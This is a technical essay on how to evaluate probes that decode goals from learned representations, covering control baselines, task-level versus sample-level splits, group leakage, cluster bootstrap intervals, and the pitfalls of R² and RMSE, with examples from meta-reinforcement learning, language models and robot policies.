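A control task changes the labels and keeps the representation, while most other baselines change the representation and keep the labels. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two approaches are equivalent for estimating information if the control is random. In practice, they test different things. An untrained encoder usually maps similar contexts to similar vectors, so it may preserve the order of the goals, whereas shuffling the labels destroys that order. A goal probe should therefore be compared with several baselines.

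| Baseline | What the probe receives | What a tie with the trained encoder would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | nothing | this probe can't decode the goal |
| Raw transitions | the context in a simple fixed form | the goal was just as easy to extract from the input |
| Untrained encoder | vectors from the same architecture with random weights | the architecture can explain the score without training |
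| Behaviour only | states and actions without rewards | the score may come from recognising who collected the data |
| Shuffled goals | the trained vectors, with goals swapped between tasks | memorising tasks can explain the score |

The raw-input baseline depends on how the experimenter summarises the context. Averaging the raw transitions makes the baseline too weak, even when the encoder also averages. In the cheetah example, the average speed over a long context does not depend on the target, and the average reward depends only on the target's distance from 1.5, so no probe, however powerful, could distinguish a target of 1.3 from one of 1.7. The encoder can preserve that distinction because it transforms each transition before averaging. A fairer baseline would give the probe the unaveraged transitions, or averages of products such as speed times reward.

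An untrained encoder avoids this problem because it has the same architecture and averages at the same stage. But it can also score surprisingly well, because its random weights compute many nonlinear features of the input, some of which may resemble speed times reward. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports an extreme case, where linear probes decoded several chemical properties about as well from an untrained network's vectors as from those of a copy trained to build drug molecules. For drug-likeness, the score was 0.586 with the trained network and 0.581 with the untrained one. No property's score differed by more than 0.036, and the untrained network was slightly ahead for molecular size and weight. Only the trained network could build good molecules, so training had clearly taught it something that these probes didn't detect.

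Results in other fields are mixed. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compared networks pretrained on brain recordings with untrained copies. The untrained copies matched or beat the originals for three of six models at identifying sleep stages, but for only one of six at detecting brain responses to events. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026), ridge probes on untrained transformers reached an average R² of 0.215 for properties of permutations. Without this baseline, an R² of 0.2 from a trained model would look like a modest success.

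Comparing the trained model with one untrained copy isn't enough, because random networks differ. In the brain-recording study, the scores of two untrained copies of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore reinitialises the model 100 times and tests whether the trained model's score lies outside the resulting spread. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, training only slightly improved the score for the latitude and longitude of place names, but by the final layers the improvement was about 25 standard deviations of the random scores, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

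The choice of layer matters too. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026), which studies networks that model materials, compares the trained network's best layer with both the same layer and the best layer of a random network. Comparing only the same layer would favour the trained network, since the experimenter chose that layer to suit it.

If a trained and an untrained encoder score equally well on a goal probe, regressing in the opposite direction, to predict z from the goal, may still distinguish them. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) measures how much of the variation in the features is a linear function of the hidden variables. In a simulation with 1,024 features, the share was about 0.2 for random features and close to 1 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights. For a goal probe, a low share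 would show that most of the variation in z is not a linear function of the goal, even if the forward probe scores well.

### When behaviour reveals the goal

The behaviour baseline matters most for agents that learn from logs. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference* explains that each training task usually has its own data-collection policy. The logged behaviour can therefore reveal the goal, as it does in the Ant-Dir logs.

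Bayes' rule shows why this matters. The probability of task k given a sequence of transitions is proportional to

p(k) · Π pₖ(rₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · πₖ(aₜ | sₜ),

where pₖ describes the task's rewards and dynamics and πₖ is the policy that collected its data. If the same policy collected the data for every task, the last factor is the same for all k and cancels. Humplik and colleagues rely on this when they show that the correct belief about the task doesn't depend on who gathered the experience. If each task has its own expert, the factor doesn't cancel, and the actions themselves become evidence about the goal.

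The effect on a probe can be dramatic. Suppose that experts collect the cheetah data, and that each runs at its target speed with a random scatter of 0.1. A linear probe on one raw speed, with no reward and no encoder, now has an R² of 0.89 and an RMSE of about 0.09. When the policy ignored the target, a linear probe on any number of speeds and rewards had an R² of 0. (An RMSE of 0.09 would also be lower than every cheetah error in the ER-TRL study, although the logs there include less skilled stages of training, so behaviour alone would reveal less.)

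For the baseline, the experimenter removes the rewards from the transitions and fits the same probe to the states and actions. When tasks differ in dynamics, such as the mass of a robot, the experimenter also removes the next state, because it legitimately reveals the mass. To measure what z adds, one can fit one probe to the behaviour alone and another to the behaviour together with z. The difference between their scores is an instance of what *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls usable conditional information, which is the information a predictor can use from one variable beyond what a second variable already provides.

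Shuffling labels within groups has a similar purpose. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. To control for this, the study shuffles the real labels among states at the same position and refits the probes. All 50 of its main probes beat this control. Their AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, is higher by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. For a goal probe, one could shuffle goals among contexts with similar behaviour, such as cheetahs running at about the same speed.

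A more direct test would use reward relabelling, a technique from training. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020) uses it to address "MDP ambiguity", the difficulty of identifying a task from logs (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of a task). As *Hindsight Foresight Relabeling for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, relabelling replaces the rewards in a log with those that another, randomly chosen task would have given. This works when tasks differ only in their rewards and the reward functions are known, as they are for the cheetah.

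An experimenter could also change the rewards in the contexts given to a trained encoder, for example by taking a log in which the cheetah runs at about 1.2 and recomputing its rewards for a target of 1.8. If the probe then predicts 1.8, the encoder relies on the rewards, whereas if it still predicts 1.2, the encoder relies on the behaviour. A prediction in between would be harder to interpret, because the altered log shows an expert consistently missing its target, which never happens in the training data.

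### Fixed word vectors and language models

In *World Properties without World Models*, first posted in March 2026, Barenholtz re-examined evidence that language models have internal maps and timelines. Earlier work had decoded the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures from the activations of Meta's Llama-2 models. As a baseline, Barenholtz fitted the same kind of ridge probe to static embeddings, fixed vectors that summarise which words tend to occur near each other.

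The simplest version averages the vectors of the words in a name. On the full data sets, these averages gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2, and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.79 to 0.84. A stronger version, Wikipedia2Vec, has one vector for each Wikipedia article, so two places with the same name have separate vectors. The table compares scores on the places and people that have an article vector.

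| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Article vectors (Wikipedia2Vec) | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

By R², the article vectors match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates. On year of death, they beat Pythia-2.8B and come close to Llama-2-7B. But the article vectors start with the correct identity of each place or person, which a language model has to work out from the name, and they were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Their scores therefore don't show that the language models only look up words.

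The language models still had some clear advantages over the article vectors. Llama-2's median error on places was less than a third of theirs, and Llama-2 ordered places within a country better (a correlation of 0.36 for latitude, compared with 0.25). When Barenholtz left whole historical periods out of the probe's training data, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia but −0.27 for the article vectors. No representation could predict the coordinates of places on a continent left out of the training data.

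Much of the high R² comes from telling countries apart, so a probe can score very well without locating places accurately within them. Predicting every place's position as the average for its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Replacing each of the Llama-2 probe's predictions with its average prediction for the true country removes all the probe's information about positions within countries, yet this raised the latitude R² from 0.88 to 0.93.

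Barenholtz also removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear function of the static word vectors could predict. The R² for latitude fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, whereas removing the same amount of variation in random directions barely changed it. Most of the information the probe used was therefore also linearly available from word associations. For a context encoder, the corresponding baseline would be a fixed summary of the transitions, such as the average of speed times reward.

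### Input embeddings and a robot's activations

In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) used an input baseline on OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot arm movements. OpenVLA learned by imitating demonstrations and wasn't trained to predict what would happen next. They tested whether its activations nevertheless contain such predictions. Their label was the change in the image's embedding over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps, and their data came from 400 episodes.

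The best probe fitted to OpenVLA's activations had an R² on test data that ranged from 0.09 for one step on the hardest set of tasks to 0.67 for 30 steps on the easiest. For comparison, Molinari and colleagues also fitted probes to the current image's embedding, before OpenVLA had processed it. The probes fitted to activations scored higher for all four sets of tasks and all four time spans, and most of the confidence intervals didn't overlap. The researchers conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model.

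They also ran permutation tests, which refit a probe to randomly shuffled labels 100 times and count how often it does as well as with the real ones. All 123 probes passed at p < 0.01, the strongest result that 100 shuffles can give. But they tested only probes with a positive R², and the test detects only whether a relation exists, so probes on the input embeddings could easily pass it too. Consecutive video frames are also nearly identical, so if they shuffled the labels frame by frame, they destroyed this regularity and made the test too easy to pass.

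The comparison with embeddings is more informative, but it was not quite even. The score for the activations is the best from linear and neural-network probes, some of which received the embeddings as well as the activations. Twelve of the 16 best probes seem to have received both. These probes can show that activations add something to the embeddings, but not that activations alone are better than embeddings.

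Averaging may also have weakened the embedding baseline. Molinari and colleagues averaged both the embeddings and the activations over all patches of the image. Averaging the embeddings discards much of the information about where objects are, just as averaging raw transitions discards whether the cheetah's target is above or below 1.5. The activations come from layers that have already combined information across patches, so their average can retain more of this spatial information. Part of the activations' advantage might therefore come from the architecture rather than from what OpenVLA learned.

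An untrained copy of OpenVLA would have tested this, since it would also combine patches before averaging. The study's closest substitute is an early checkpoint, whose activations often beat the embeddings but sometimes did worse. The fully trained model's advantage over the embeddings was larger and more consistent, which suggests that training contributed to it. But the early checkpoint had already had some training, so its results can't show how much of the score comes from the architecture alone.

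## How does the choice of held-out data change the conclusion?

A probe can score well by identifying which task a vector comes from and outputting that task's memorised label, as the shuffled-goal control shows. This works only if the test vectors come from tasks in the training set, so the conclusion depends heavily on which vectors the experimenter holds out.

In *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial mainly for medical researchers, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) advise that researchers should generally first decide what will be new when the model is in use, then hold out exactly that. A classifier of brain recordings that works on new recordings from patients in its training data may still fail on a new patient.

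### Three kinds of split

For a goal probe, the new thing can be a sample, a goal or a range of goals.

| Split | Test data | Cheetah example | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-level | new samples from tasks in the probe's training data | more contexts for targets of 1.2 and 1.7, after training on both | the representation distinguishes these tasks |
| Task-level | every sample from tasks left out of training, with goals inside the range | a target of 1.45, after training on 1.4, 1.5 and others | the representation is arranged by goal, so the probe can place a new one |
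| Extrapolation | tasks with goals beyond the range | a target of 2.3, after training on targets from 1 to 2 | the rule that links vectors to goals continues outside the range |

The range in the last row is the probe's training range, which may differ from the agent's. Fitting a probe to some out-of-distribution tasks and testing it on others checks whether the encoder arranges unfamiliar goals in some orderly way. Fitting the probe to in-distribution tasks and testing it on out-of-distribution ones checks whether the encoder uses the same arrangement for both. An encoder that passes the first check can still fail the second.

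### Twenty clusters in no particular order

Suppose an encoder maps every context from task k to a point near a centre cₖ, and the positions of the 20 centres have nothing to do with the goals. A linear probe fits the centres perfectly if it can satisfy

w · cₖ + b = yₖ  for k = 1, …, 20.

These equations have a solution for every set of goals exactly when the centres are affinely independent, which means that no centre lies in the flat space through the others. Three points must form a triangle, which takes two dimensions, and four must form a tetrahedron, which takes three. Twenty points need at least 19 dimensions.

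For a concrete case, give each task its own coordinate. The centre for task k has a 1 in coordinate k and 0 in the other 19, and every sample adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each coordinate. The probe can then use the goals themselves as weights, predicting y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + … + y₂₀z₂₀. On a sample-level split, the best linear probe has

R² = 1 / (1 + 20 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.95.

The goals don't appear in this formula, so the score is the same however one shuffles them.

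If one task is left out of the training data, its coordinate contains only noise in the remaining samples, so the probe gives it almost no weight and predicts roughly the mean of the other 19 goals. Repeating this for each task gives an R² slightly below 0, whereas the other split gives a near-perfect score with the same vectors and the same kind of probe.

A linear probe on fewer than 19 dimensions can still partly memorise the goals. With d dimensions and tight clusters in random positions, it fits about d/19 of the variance in the goals, so five dimensions give an R² of roughly 0.26. An RBF kernel probe can reproduce any goals y even when 20 clusters lie along a line, because the kernel matrix K of distinct points is always invertible and the probe can set α = K⁻¹y. In practice, the kernel must also be narrow compared with the gaps between clusters, or noise will dominate the fit.

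Real encoders are unlikely to place clusters completely at random. Targets of 1.4 and 1.5 produce similar rewards for similar behaviour, so a smooth encoder will tend to put them close together even if its training doesn't require it. But a loss that pushes different tasks apart counteracts this tendency, and measuring how much of the order remains requires a task-level split.

### What the ER-TRL probe tested

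Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues split the data by sample, training the probe on about 800 labelled examples from each of the 20 test tasks and testing it on about 200 more from each. In all eight environments, the vectors have enough dimensions for the 20 task centres to be affinely independent.

Low errors in this design show that the vectors distinguish the tasks, even though the encoders were trained on none of the 20 test tasks and half of those tasks lay outside the training range. The errors don't show whether the vectors are arranged by goal. They also don't show whether the probe can extrapolate, because its training data included the out-of-distribution tasks, which were new only to the agent.

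The split may also have affected the comparison between encoders. OfflinePEARL is the only one of the five trained without a loss that separates tasks. Its higher errors could mean that it arranges goals less well, or only that its clusters are less distinct, which would make their labels harder to memorise.

A better test would leave out each task in turn and fit the probe to the other 19. If the vectors have been stored, this requires only 20 fits per encoder. Adding more tasks would be better still. A simulator accepts any target speed, so the main work is collecting data. Using one policy for every new task, instead of training an expert for each, would reduce that work and remove behaviour as a clue to the goal.

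### Whole countries left out

The same problem came up in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, a study of Llama-2's internal maps that *World Properties without World Models* later re-examined. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) pointed out that a probe could predict the coordinates of places well even if the model contained no map. Suppose the model has a separate feature for each country, active only for places in that country. The probe can give each feature a weight equal to the country's latitude and so place every city at the centre of its country. The coordinates would then come from the probe's weights, and the model would represent only which country each place is in.

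Countries correspond to tasks here, so the remedy is to hold out whole countries. Gurnee and Tegmark did this and also held out US states, boroughs of New York City, centuries, decades and years. They scored the results by proximity error. For a given place, this is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the errors for their largest model, Llama-2-70b.

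| Data | Held-out group | Error with the group in training | Error with the group held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error more than doubled for countries and came close to chance for boroughs, but hardly changed for dates. In plots of the held-out countries and states, the probes tended to place them in the right direction relative to other places but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the models have spatial features, with the probe memorising how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They also noted that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features, such as one for each wider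 region, could produce the same result.

A held-out country usually has neighbours in the training data, so a probe trained on France and Portugal can place Spain fairly well using only a feature for south-western Europe. Holding out a continent removes most of these neighbours, and *World Properties without World Models* found that no representation passed that test. For goal probes, holding out single tasks is a similarly easy test when the goals are close together. Holding out every target between 1.4 and 1.6 would be a harder test that still doesn't require extrapolation.

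### Related samples on both sides of a split

Group leakage occurs when samples from the same source end up in both the training and the test data. One example comes from *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026), which corrects its own first version. Kirin gave a small language model pairs of replies to the same request and probed its activations to predict which reply a person had preferred. The first version reported 84.5% accuracy for a linear probe.

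Each pair contributed two rows with opposite labels: the difference between the two replies' vectors, and the negative of that difference. Kirin split the rows at random, so many test rows were exact negatives of training rows. The probe had no constant term, so if it got a training row right, it also got the negative right. After Kirin split the data by pair and fixed a smaller error in the truncation of long conversations, the accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

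A second probe, which judged each reply separately, scored 21.75%, far below chance. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training data. It shared the whole conversation but had the opposite label, so a probe that recognised the conversation gave the wrong answer. Kirin first interpreted the low score as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies. When the data was split by pair, so that both replies stayed on the same side, the probe labelled 54.9% of replies correctly. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports the same effect in a probe for conflicts between a prompt and a model's memory. At one layer, that probe's accuracy was 0.244 with a random split and 0.56 with a split by example.

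In goal regression, samples from the same task share a label, so leakage raises the probe's score, and there is no suspiciously low score to reveal it. Kirin suggests counting the groups that appear on both sides of the split, which should be zero. The group identifiers also need checking. In a companion paper, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), Kirin found that 195 mathematics items with clashing identifiers had crossed a split meant to keep questions apart. A probe that ranked candidate answers scored 0.669 on that split and 0.627 on one without those items, although a small part of the drop may come from a change in how Kirin scored ties.

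Leakage can also distort comparisons between methods. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested ways of detecting a language model's wrong answers to questions about scientists. With questions split at random, a neural-network probe on Llama had an AUROC of 0.808, and a perturbation-based method had 0.819. With all questions about a person kept on the same side of the split, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.626, while the perturbation-based method's fell only to 0.794. A task-level split could change the ranking of encoders in the ER-TRL study if some make tasks easier to memorise than others.

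A grouped split doesn't always lower the score. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) probed five language models for errors in written reasoning, using several variants of each problem. Keeping all variants of a problem on the same side of the split changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003. The probes also detected types of error that were missing from their training data, so they had evidently learned something more general than individual problems.

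### Twenty tasks are a sample of twenty

Collecting more transitions from the same tasks gives a more precise estimate of the error on those tasks but adds little information about new tasks. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which count as 30 independent observations if the aim is to predict results for new people. By the same reasoning, the 20,000 vectors in each ER-TRL environment count as 20 independent observations if the aim is to predict results for new tasks.

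Treating samples from the same task as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty in a probe's RMSE. Suppose that a probe makes the same error on every sample from a task, and that these errors are normally distributed across tasks. The RMSE estimated from T tasks then has a standard error of about 1/√(2T) of its value. For 20 tasks, that is 16%, so a 95% interval extends roughly 31% to either side. Treating 20,000 samples from those tasks as independent would give a standard error of 0.5%, about 30 times too small. Reducing the true standard error to 5% would take 200 tasks. Errors usually vary within a task as well, so the real gap is somewhat smaller, but adding samples from the same tasks doesn't reduce the uncertainty due to variation between tasks.

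On Cheetah-Vel, the linear errors of the four encoders trained to separate tasks differ by at most about 14%, and that difference may well be noise if the claim is about new target speeds. If every repetition used the same 20 tasks, the small ± values don't rule this out, because they don't include the variation between tasks.

An experimenter can estimate an interval by resampling whole tasks, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

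1. Leave out each task in turn, fit the probe to the others and store its predictions for the missing task.
2. Draw 20 tasks at random with replacement. Include all of a task's predictions each time it comes up.
3. Compute the RMSE of the drawn predictions.
4. Repeat the last two steps 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*World Properties without World Models* resamples held-out topics in this way when it tests emotion probes on stories, and Kirin resamples questions rather than the several answers to each question. When comparing two methods, both use the same draws for each method and compute the difference each time. Taking the difference cancels much of the variation, because a task that is hard for one encoder is often hard for another.

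With only 20 tasks, such intervals tend to be a little too narrow. They also leave out the variation from retraining the encoder, which requires separate training runs to measure. Baygin and colleagues warn against two common substitutes. The spread of scores across cross-validation folds isn't a confidence interval, because the folds share most of their training data. Averaging over many repeated sample-level splits gives a steady estimate, but only of performance on familiar tasks.

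### When the probe can't extrapolate

A probe can fail beyond its training range even if the representation is perfect. Suppose z is the target speed. A linear probe trained on targets from 1 to 2 will predict 2.5 correctly. An RBF kernel probe, fitted to centred labels, adds up contributions from its training examples, and these shrink with distance. With a width σ of 0.1, even the nearest training example to 2.5 is five widths away and has a similarity of about 0.000004. With a moderate penalty, the sum therefore almost vanishes and the probe predicts about 1.5, the mean of the training goals. Support vector regression with this kernel does the same, except that it returns to its fitted constant, which may not be exactly the mean.

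Far from its training data, a kernel ridge regression probe with an RBF kernel makes predictions close to zero. Physicists call this mean reversion when it happens in Gaussian processes, whose average prediction has the same formula. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) illustrates it by fitting 15 noisy points from a rising wave. Far from those points, the predictions return to zero instead of following the rise. The remedy is to include a trend that continues outside the data, or to use a kernel that isn't purely local. For a goal probe, this could mean adding a linear term to the RBF kernel.

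Mean reversion can also make the results of a task-level split misleading. *Additive Gaussian Processes* (2011) explains that local kernels need training examples near every relevant combination of inputs. With 20 coordinates and only 19 training tasks, a new task's vectors may be far from all the others even if its goal lies between theirs. The kernel probe would then predict a constant, just as it would if the clusters were in random order. If a linear probe succeeded on the same split, that would show that the kernel caused the failure.

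Linear probes extrapolate badly when the representation varies nonlinearly with the goal. The ER-TRL encoder passes its output through tanh, which flattens out as it approaches 1 and −1. Suppose the representation is z = tanh(2(v* − 1.5)), where v* is the target. This function is nearly straight for targets between 1 and 2, and a linear probe fitted to that range has an R² of 0.995. But the same probe predicts 2.07 for a target of 2.5. A new linear probe fitted to targets between 2 and 2.5 has an R² of about 0.95, so the representation still encodes the goal in that range.

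The best probe for extrapolation can also depend on which region is held out. *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings* (2026) predicts the locations of farms from embeddings of satellite data, leaving out one country at a time. For one set of embeddings, a small neural network had an error of 232 km on farms in Spain, compared with 372 km for ridge regression and 633 km for ordinary least squares. In Romania, the order was reversed, with errors of 1,515, 1,058 and 884 km respectively. Romania had only two farms in the data, so its figures are unreliable. Still, an experimenter who used a single probe could easily have blamed the embeddings for a failure that another probe would have avoided.

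### A robot policy in altered scenes

The practical solution is to compare a transferred probe with a refitted one. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) did this in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* for Pi0, a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained Pi0 on four sets of ten simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, taking the tasks one after another and mixing in stored examples from earlier ones. They then tested it in the original scenes and in versions with changed lighting, background, camera angle, object layout, robot starting position, instruction wording or sensor noise.

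In the original scenes, Pi0 hardly forgot anything. Its success rate on earlier tasks changed by less than 0.04 on average as it learned later ones. In the altered scenes, this rate fell by an average of 0.16 to 0.48, depending on the set of tasks, and often reached zero after it learned one or two more.

Ruiz and colleagues used linear probes to test whether the information needed for the tasks had disappeared. They recorded activations after the model had combined images and text, and also in the part that produces actions, and averaged each set over tokens. The labels were the 3D positions of the robot's gripper and the object it had to move. The gripper's position is easier to predict because Pi0 receives the robot's joint state as input but has to locate the object from the images.

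For every task and every stage of training, they made three comparisons:

- A probe fitted and tested in the original scenes, with five-fold cross-validation.
- The same probes, without refitting, tested in the altered scenes.
- New probes fitted and tested in the altered scenes, again with cross-validation.

All frames from an episode stayed in the same fold, which ensures that the test episodes are new, but not the tasks.

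The transferred probes did worst in 96.6% of cases for the gripper and 92.9% for the object, and many scored far below a constant prediction. For the object, the median R² was −1.32 on combined image and text activations and −3.33 on action activations. Refitting recovered much of the loss in most cases, though usually not all of it. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that most of the information was still accessible in the altered scenes, but in a form that the original probes could not decode.

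That conclusion seems right for linear decoding, since the refitted probes could not otherwise have succeeded on new episodes. The size of the collapse is less certain. The probes used ordinary least squares, which can put large weights on directions that hardly vary in the training data. If a new camera angle shifts the activations along those directions, the predictions can be far off even when most of the representation is unchanged. A ridge penalty would have limited this, so some of the collapse may be due to the probe. The results also come from one model and one training run, and a few combinations of task and alteration had as few as four scenes.

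If the refitted score is also low, the cause may still be the images rather than the representation, because dim or noisy images contain less information about where an object is. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured this effect in transformers trained to combine the results of several simulated studies, where the true answers are known. To weight the studies correctly, a transformer has to infer how much their true effects differ (the heterogeneity). When the studies became noisier than those in training, the probe's R² for heterogeneity fell from 0.64 to 0.34.

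Because Garg had generated the data, it was possible to calculate the best R² any method could achieve from the full input. That ceiling fell from 0.76 to 0.40, so the probe recovered 84% of the available information before the change and 85% after it. The same issue can affect a goal probe. For example, a walker with an unfamiliar mass can fall over at once, leaving little evidence about the mass in the context. The exact ceiling is rarely known for such agents, but a strong probe fitted to raw contexts from the same tasks would give a rough estimate.

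## How does the error metric change the conclusion?

On Cheetah-Vel, a linear probe on ER-TRL's vectors has an RMSE of 0.179. If the error is about the same at every speed, this corresponds to an R² of roughly 0.90 over the full range of test speeds (0.5 to 2.5), but only 0.62 over the training speeds (1 to 2). The predictions are equally accurate in both cases, but R² is lower over the training speeds because they vary less.

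### RMSE needs a constant baseline

The probe errors of Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues are in different units for different environments. ER-TRL's linear error is 0.455 radians in Ant-Dir and 0.179 metres per second in Cheetah-Vel, so the two can't be compared directly. Dividing each error by its constant baseline removes the units.

The paper gives the ranges of the goals but not the goals themselves, so the baselines here are estimates that assume the goals are evenly spread. In Cheetah-Vel, half of the test speeds lie between 1 and 2, where the average squared distance from the mean of 1.5 is 0.083. The other half lie between 0.5 and 1 or between 2 and 2.5, where it is 0.583. These average 0.333, and the square root, 0.58, is the baseline. The same calculation for Ant-Dir gives 1.54 radians. Since R² = 1 − (RMSE / baseline)², ER-TRL's errors correspond to an R² of about 0.90 in Cheetah-Vel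 and 0.91 in Ant-Dir.

OfflinePEARL's encoder seems to have collapsed in both direction environments, so its kernel-probe error of 1.36 radians in each is a measured baseline. The goals in Ant-Dir were therefore probably less spread out than the estimate of 1.54 suggests. Using 1.36 instead lowers ER-TRL's R² to 0.89.

The table below uses the measured baseline for the two direction environments and estimates for the rest. All baselines and R² values are calculated from the published errors and ranges, not taken from the paper. The hopper and walker values are based on the assumption that the label is the scaling factor itself and that the factors are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale.

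| Environment | Constant baseline | ER-TRL, linear RMSE | ER-TRL, R² | OfflinePEARL, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-Vel | 0.58 | 0.179 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Ant-Dir | 1.36 | 0.455 | 0.89 | −0.44 |
| Humanoid-Dir | 1.36 | 0.854 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Hopper-Mass | 0.42 | 0.227 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Hopper-Friction | 0.42 | 0.255 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Walker-Mass | 0.42 | 0.279 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Walker-Friction | 0.42 | 0.353 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

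Walker-Friction has a lower RMSE than Ant-Dir, but its R² of 0.29 is less than a third of Ant-Dir's, and even that may be too high. The five encoders' linear errors on this task all lie between 0.353 and 0.372. If any of those encoders has no information about friction, the true baseline is about 0.37 and ER-TRL's R² is only about 0.1. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues mark ER-TRL's error as the lowest in its row and statistically significant, but a probe that predicts friction hardly better than a constant could still produce that result. The standard deviation of the test labels, which is easy to compute, would give the true baseline.

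### A wider range of goals raises R²

R² measures the probe's error relative to the spread of the goals, so adding extreme goals raises it even if the predictions get no better. Suppose a representation encodes only whether the cheetah's target is below 1, between 1 and 2, or above 2. The best probe predicts the middle of each band (0.75, 1.5 or 2.25). Its R² is 0.84 over the full range of test speeds, even though it predicts 1.5 for targets of both 1.1 and 1.9. Within the training range, its R² is 0.

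The ER-TRL probe's RMSE pools in-distribution and out-of-distribution tasks, so an overall error of 0.179 could come from an error of 0.10 on in-distribution speeds and 0.23 on out-of-distribution speeds, or the reverse. Separate scores for the two ranges, each with its own baseline, would distinguish these cases. They would also make it easier to compare studies that use different ranges.

### Negative values and small test sets

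R² has no lower limit, so a few very negative scores can dominate an average. Ruiz and colleagues plotted every score below −1 at −1. Their transferred robot probes had a median R² as low as −3.33. An R² of −3.33 means the squared error is 4.33 times that of the constant prediction, so the RMSE is about twice as large.

A negative R² on validation data is often a sign that a model does not generalise. *Machine learning approaches linking brain function to behavior*, which uses brain activity to predict how quickly people can stop an action, interprets it this way. Simmons (2026), in *Figuring Out Figure 1*, describes an exception. The data came from 15 repetitions of a psychology experiment, and the model predicted people's ratings from a single yes-or-no variable, so it could hardly overfit. Yet for one sample of 113 people, ten-fold cross-validation gave an average R² of −0.88.

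Most of that came from one fold with an R² of −8.08. Nearly all 11 people in it had given the top rating of 9, so their own mean, 8.73, predicted their ratings almost perfectly. The model was fitted only to the other 102 people, whose mean was 6.91. The fitted model was almost the same as in another fold, where R² was 0.02. With three larger folds, the average R² rose to 0.03. Across all 15 samples, the model's RMSE on new data was nearly identical to its RMSE on the data used to fit it, so there was no sign of overfitting.

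Small folds are a serious problem for task-level splits. If a fold contains one task, every label is the same, so the denominator of R² is zero and the score is undefined. If it contains two tasks, with targets of 1.4 and 1.5, and the probe is wrong by 0.1 on each, R² is −3. The same errors on targets spread evenly from 1 to 2 would give an R² of 0.88. Collecting the predictions from all the folds and computing one R² at the end fixes this. When Simmons did so, the lowest score among the 15 samples was −0.15 instead of −0.88.

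### Predicting each task by the mean of the others

Even with pooled predictions, the score of a probe that knows nothing isn't exactly zero. Suppose there are 20 tasks, and the probe predicts each one's goal by the mean of the other 19. If ȳ is the mean of all 20 goals, the prediction for task k is

ŷₖ = (20ȳ − yₖ) / 19,

so the error is

yₖ − ŷₖ = (20/19)(yₖ − ȳ).

Every error is 20/19 times as large as the error from predicting ȳ. R² is therefore 1 − (20/19)², or about −0.11, whatever the goals are.

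The correlation between predictions and goals is much more misleading. Each prediction is the mean of the other goals, so the higher the held-out goal, the lower the prediction. The predictions fall on a straight line with a slope of −1/19, so their correlation with the goals is exactly −1. Simmons points out that a popular package for the programming language R reports the squared correlation as R². On these pooled predictions, that formula would give a perfect score of 1 even though the probe doesn't use the representation.

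The uninformative probe scores −0.11 because the usual formula compares it with the mean of the test goals, which includes the goal being predicted. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2024), in *Out-of-Sample R2*, treat the score as a comparison between two predictive models and derive a standard error for it. If the simpler model predicts the mean of the training goals, the probe scores exactly 0. With thousands of training goals, the choice of mean makes almost no difference, but with 19 it can turn a weak positive score into a negative one.

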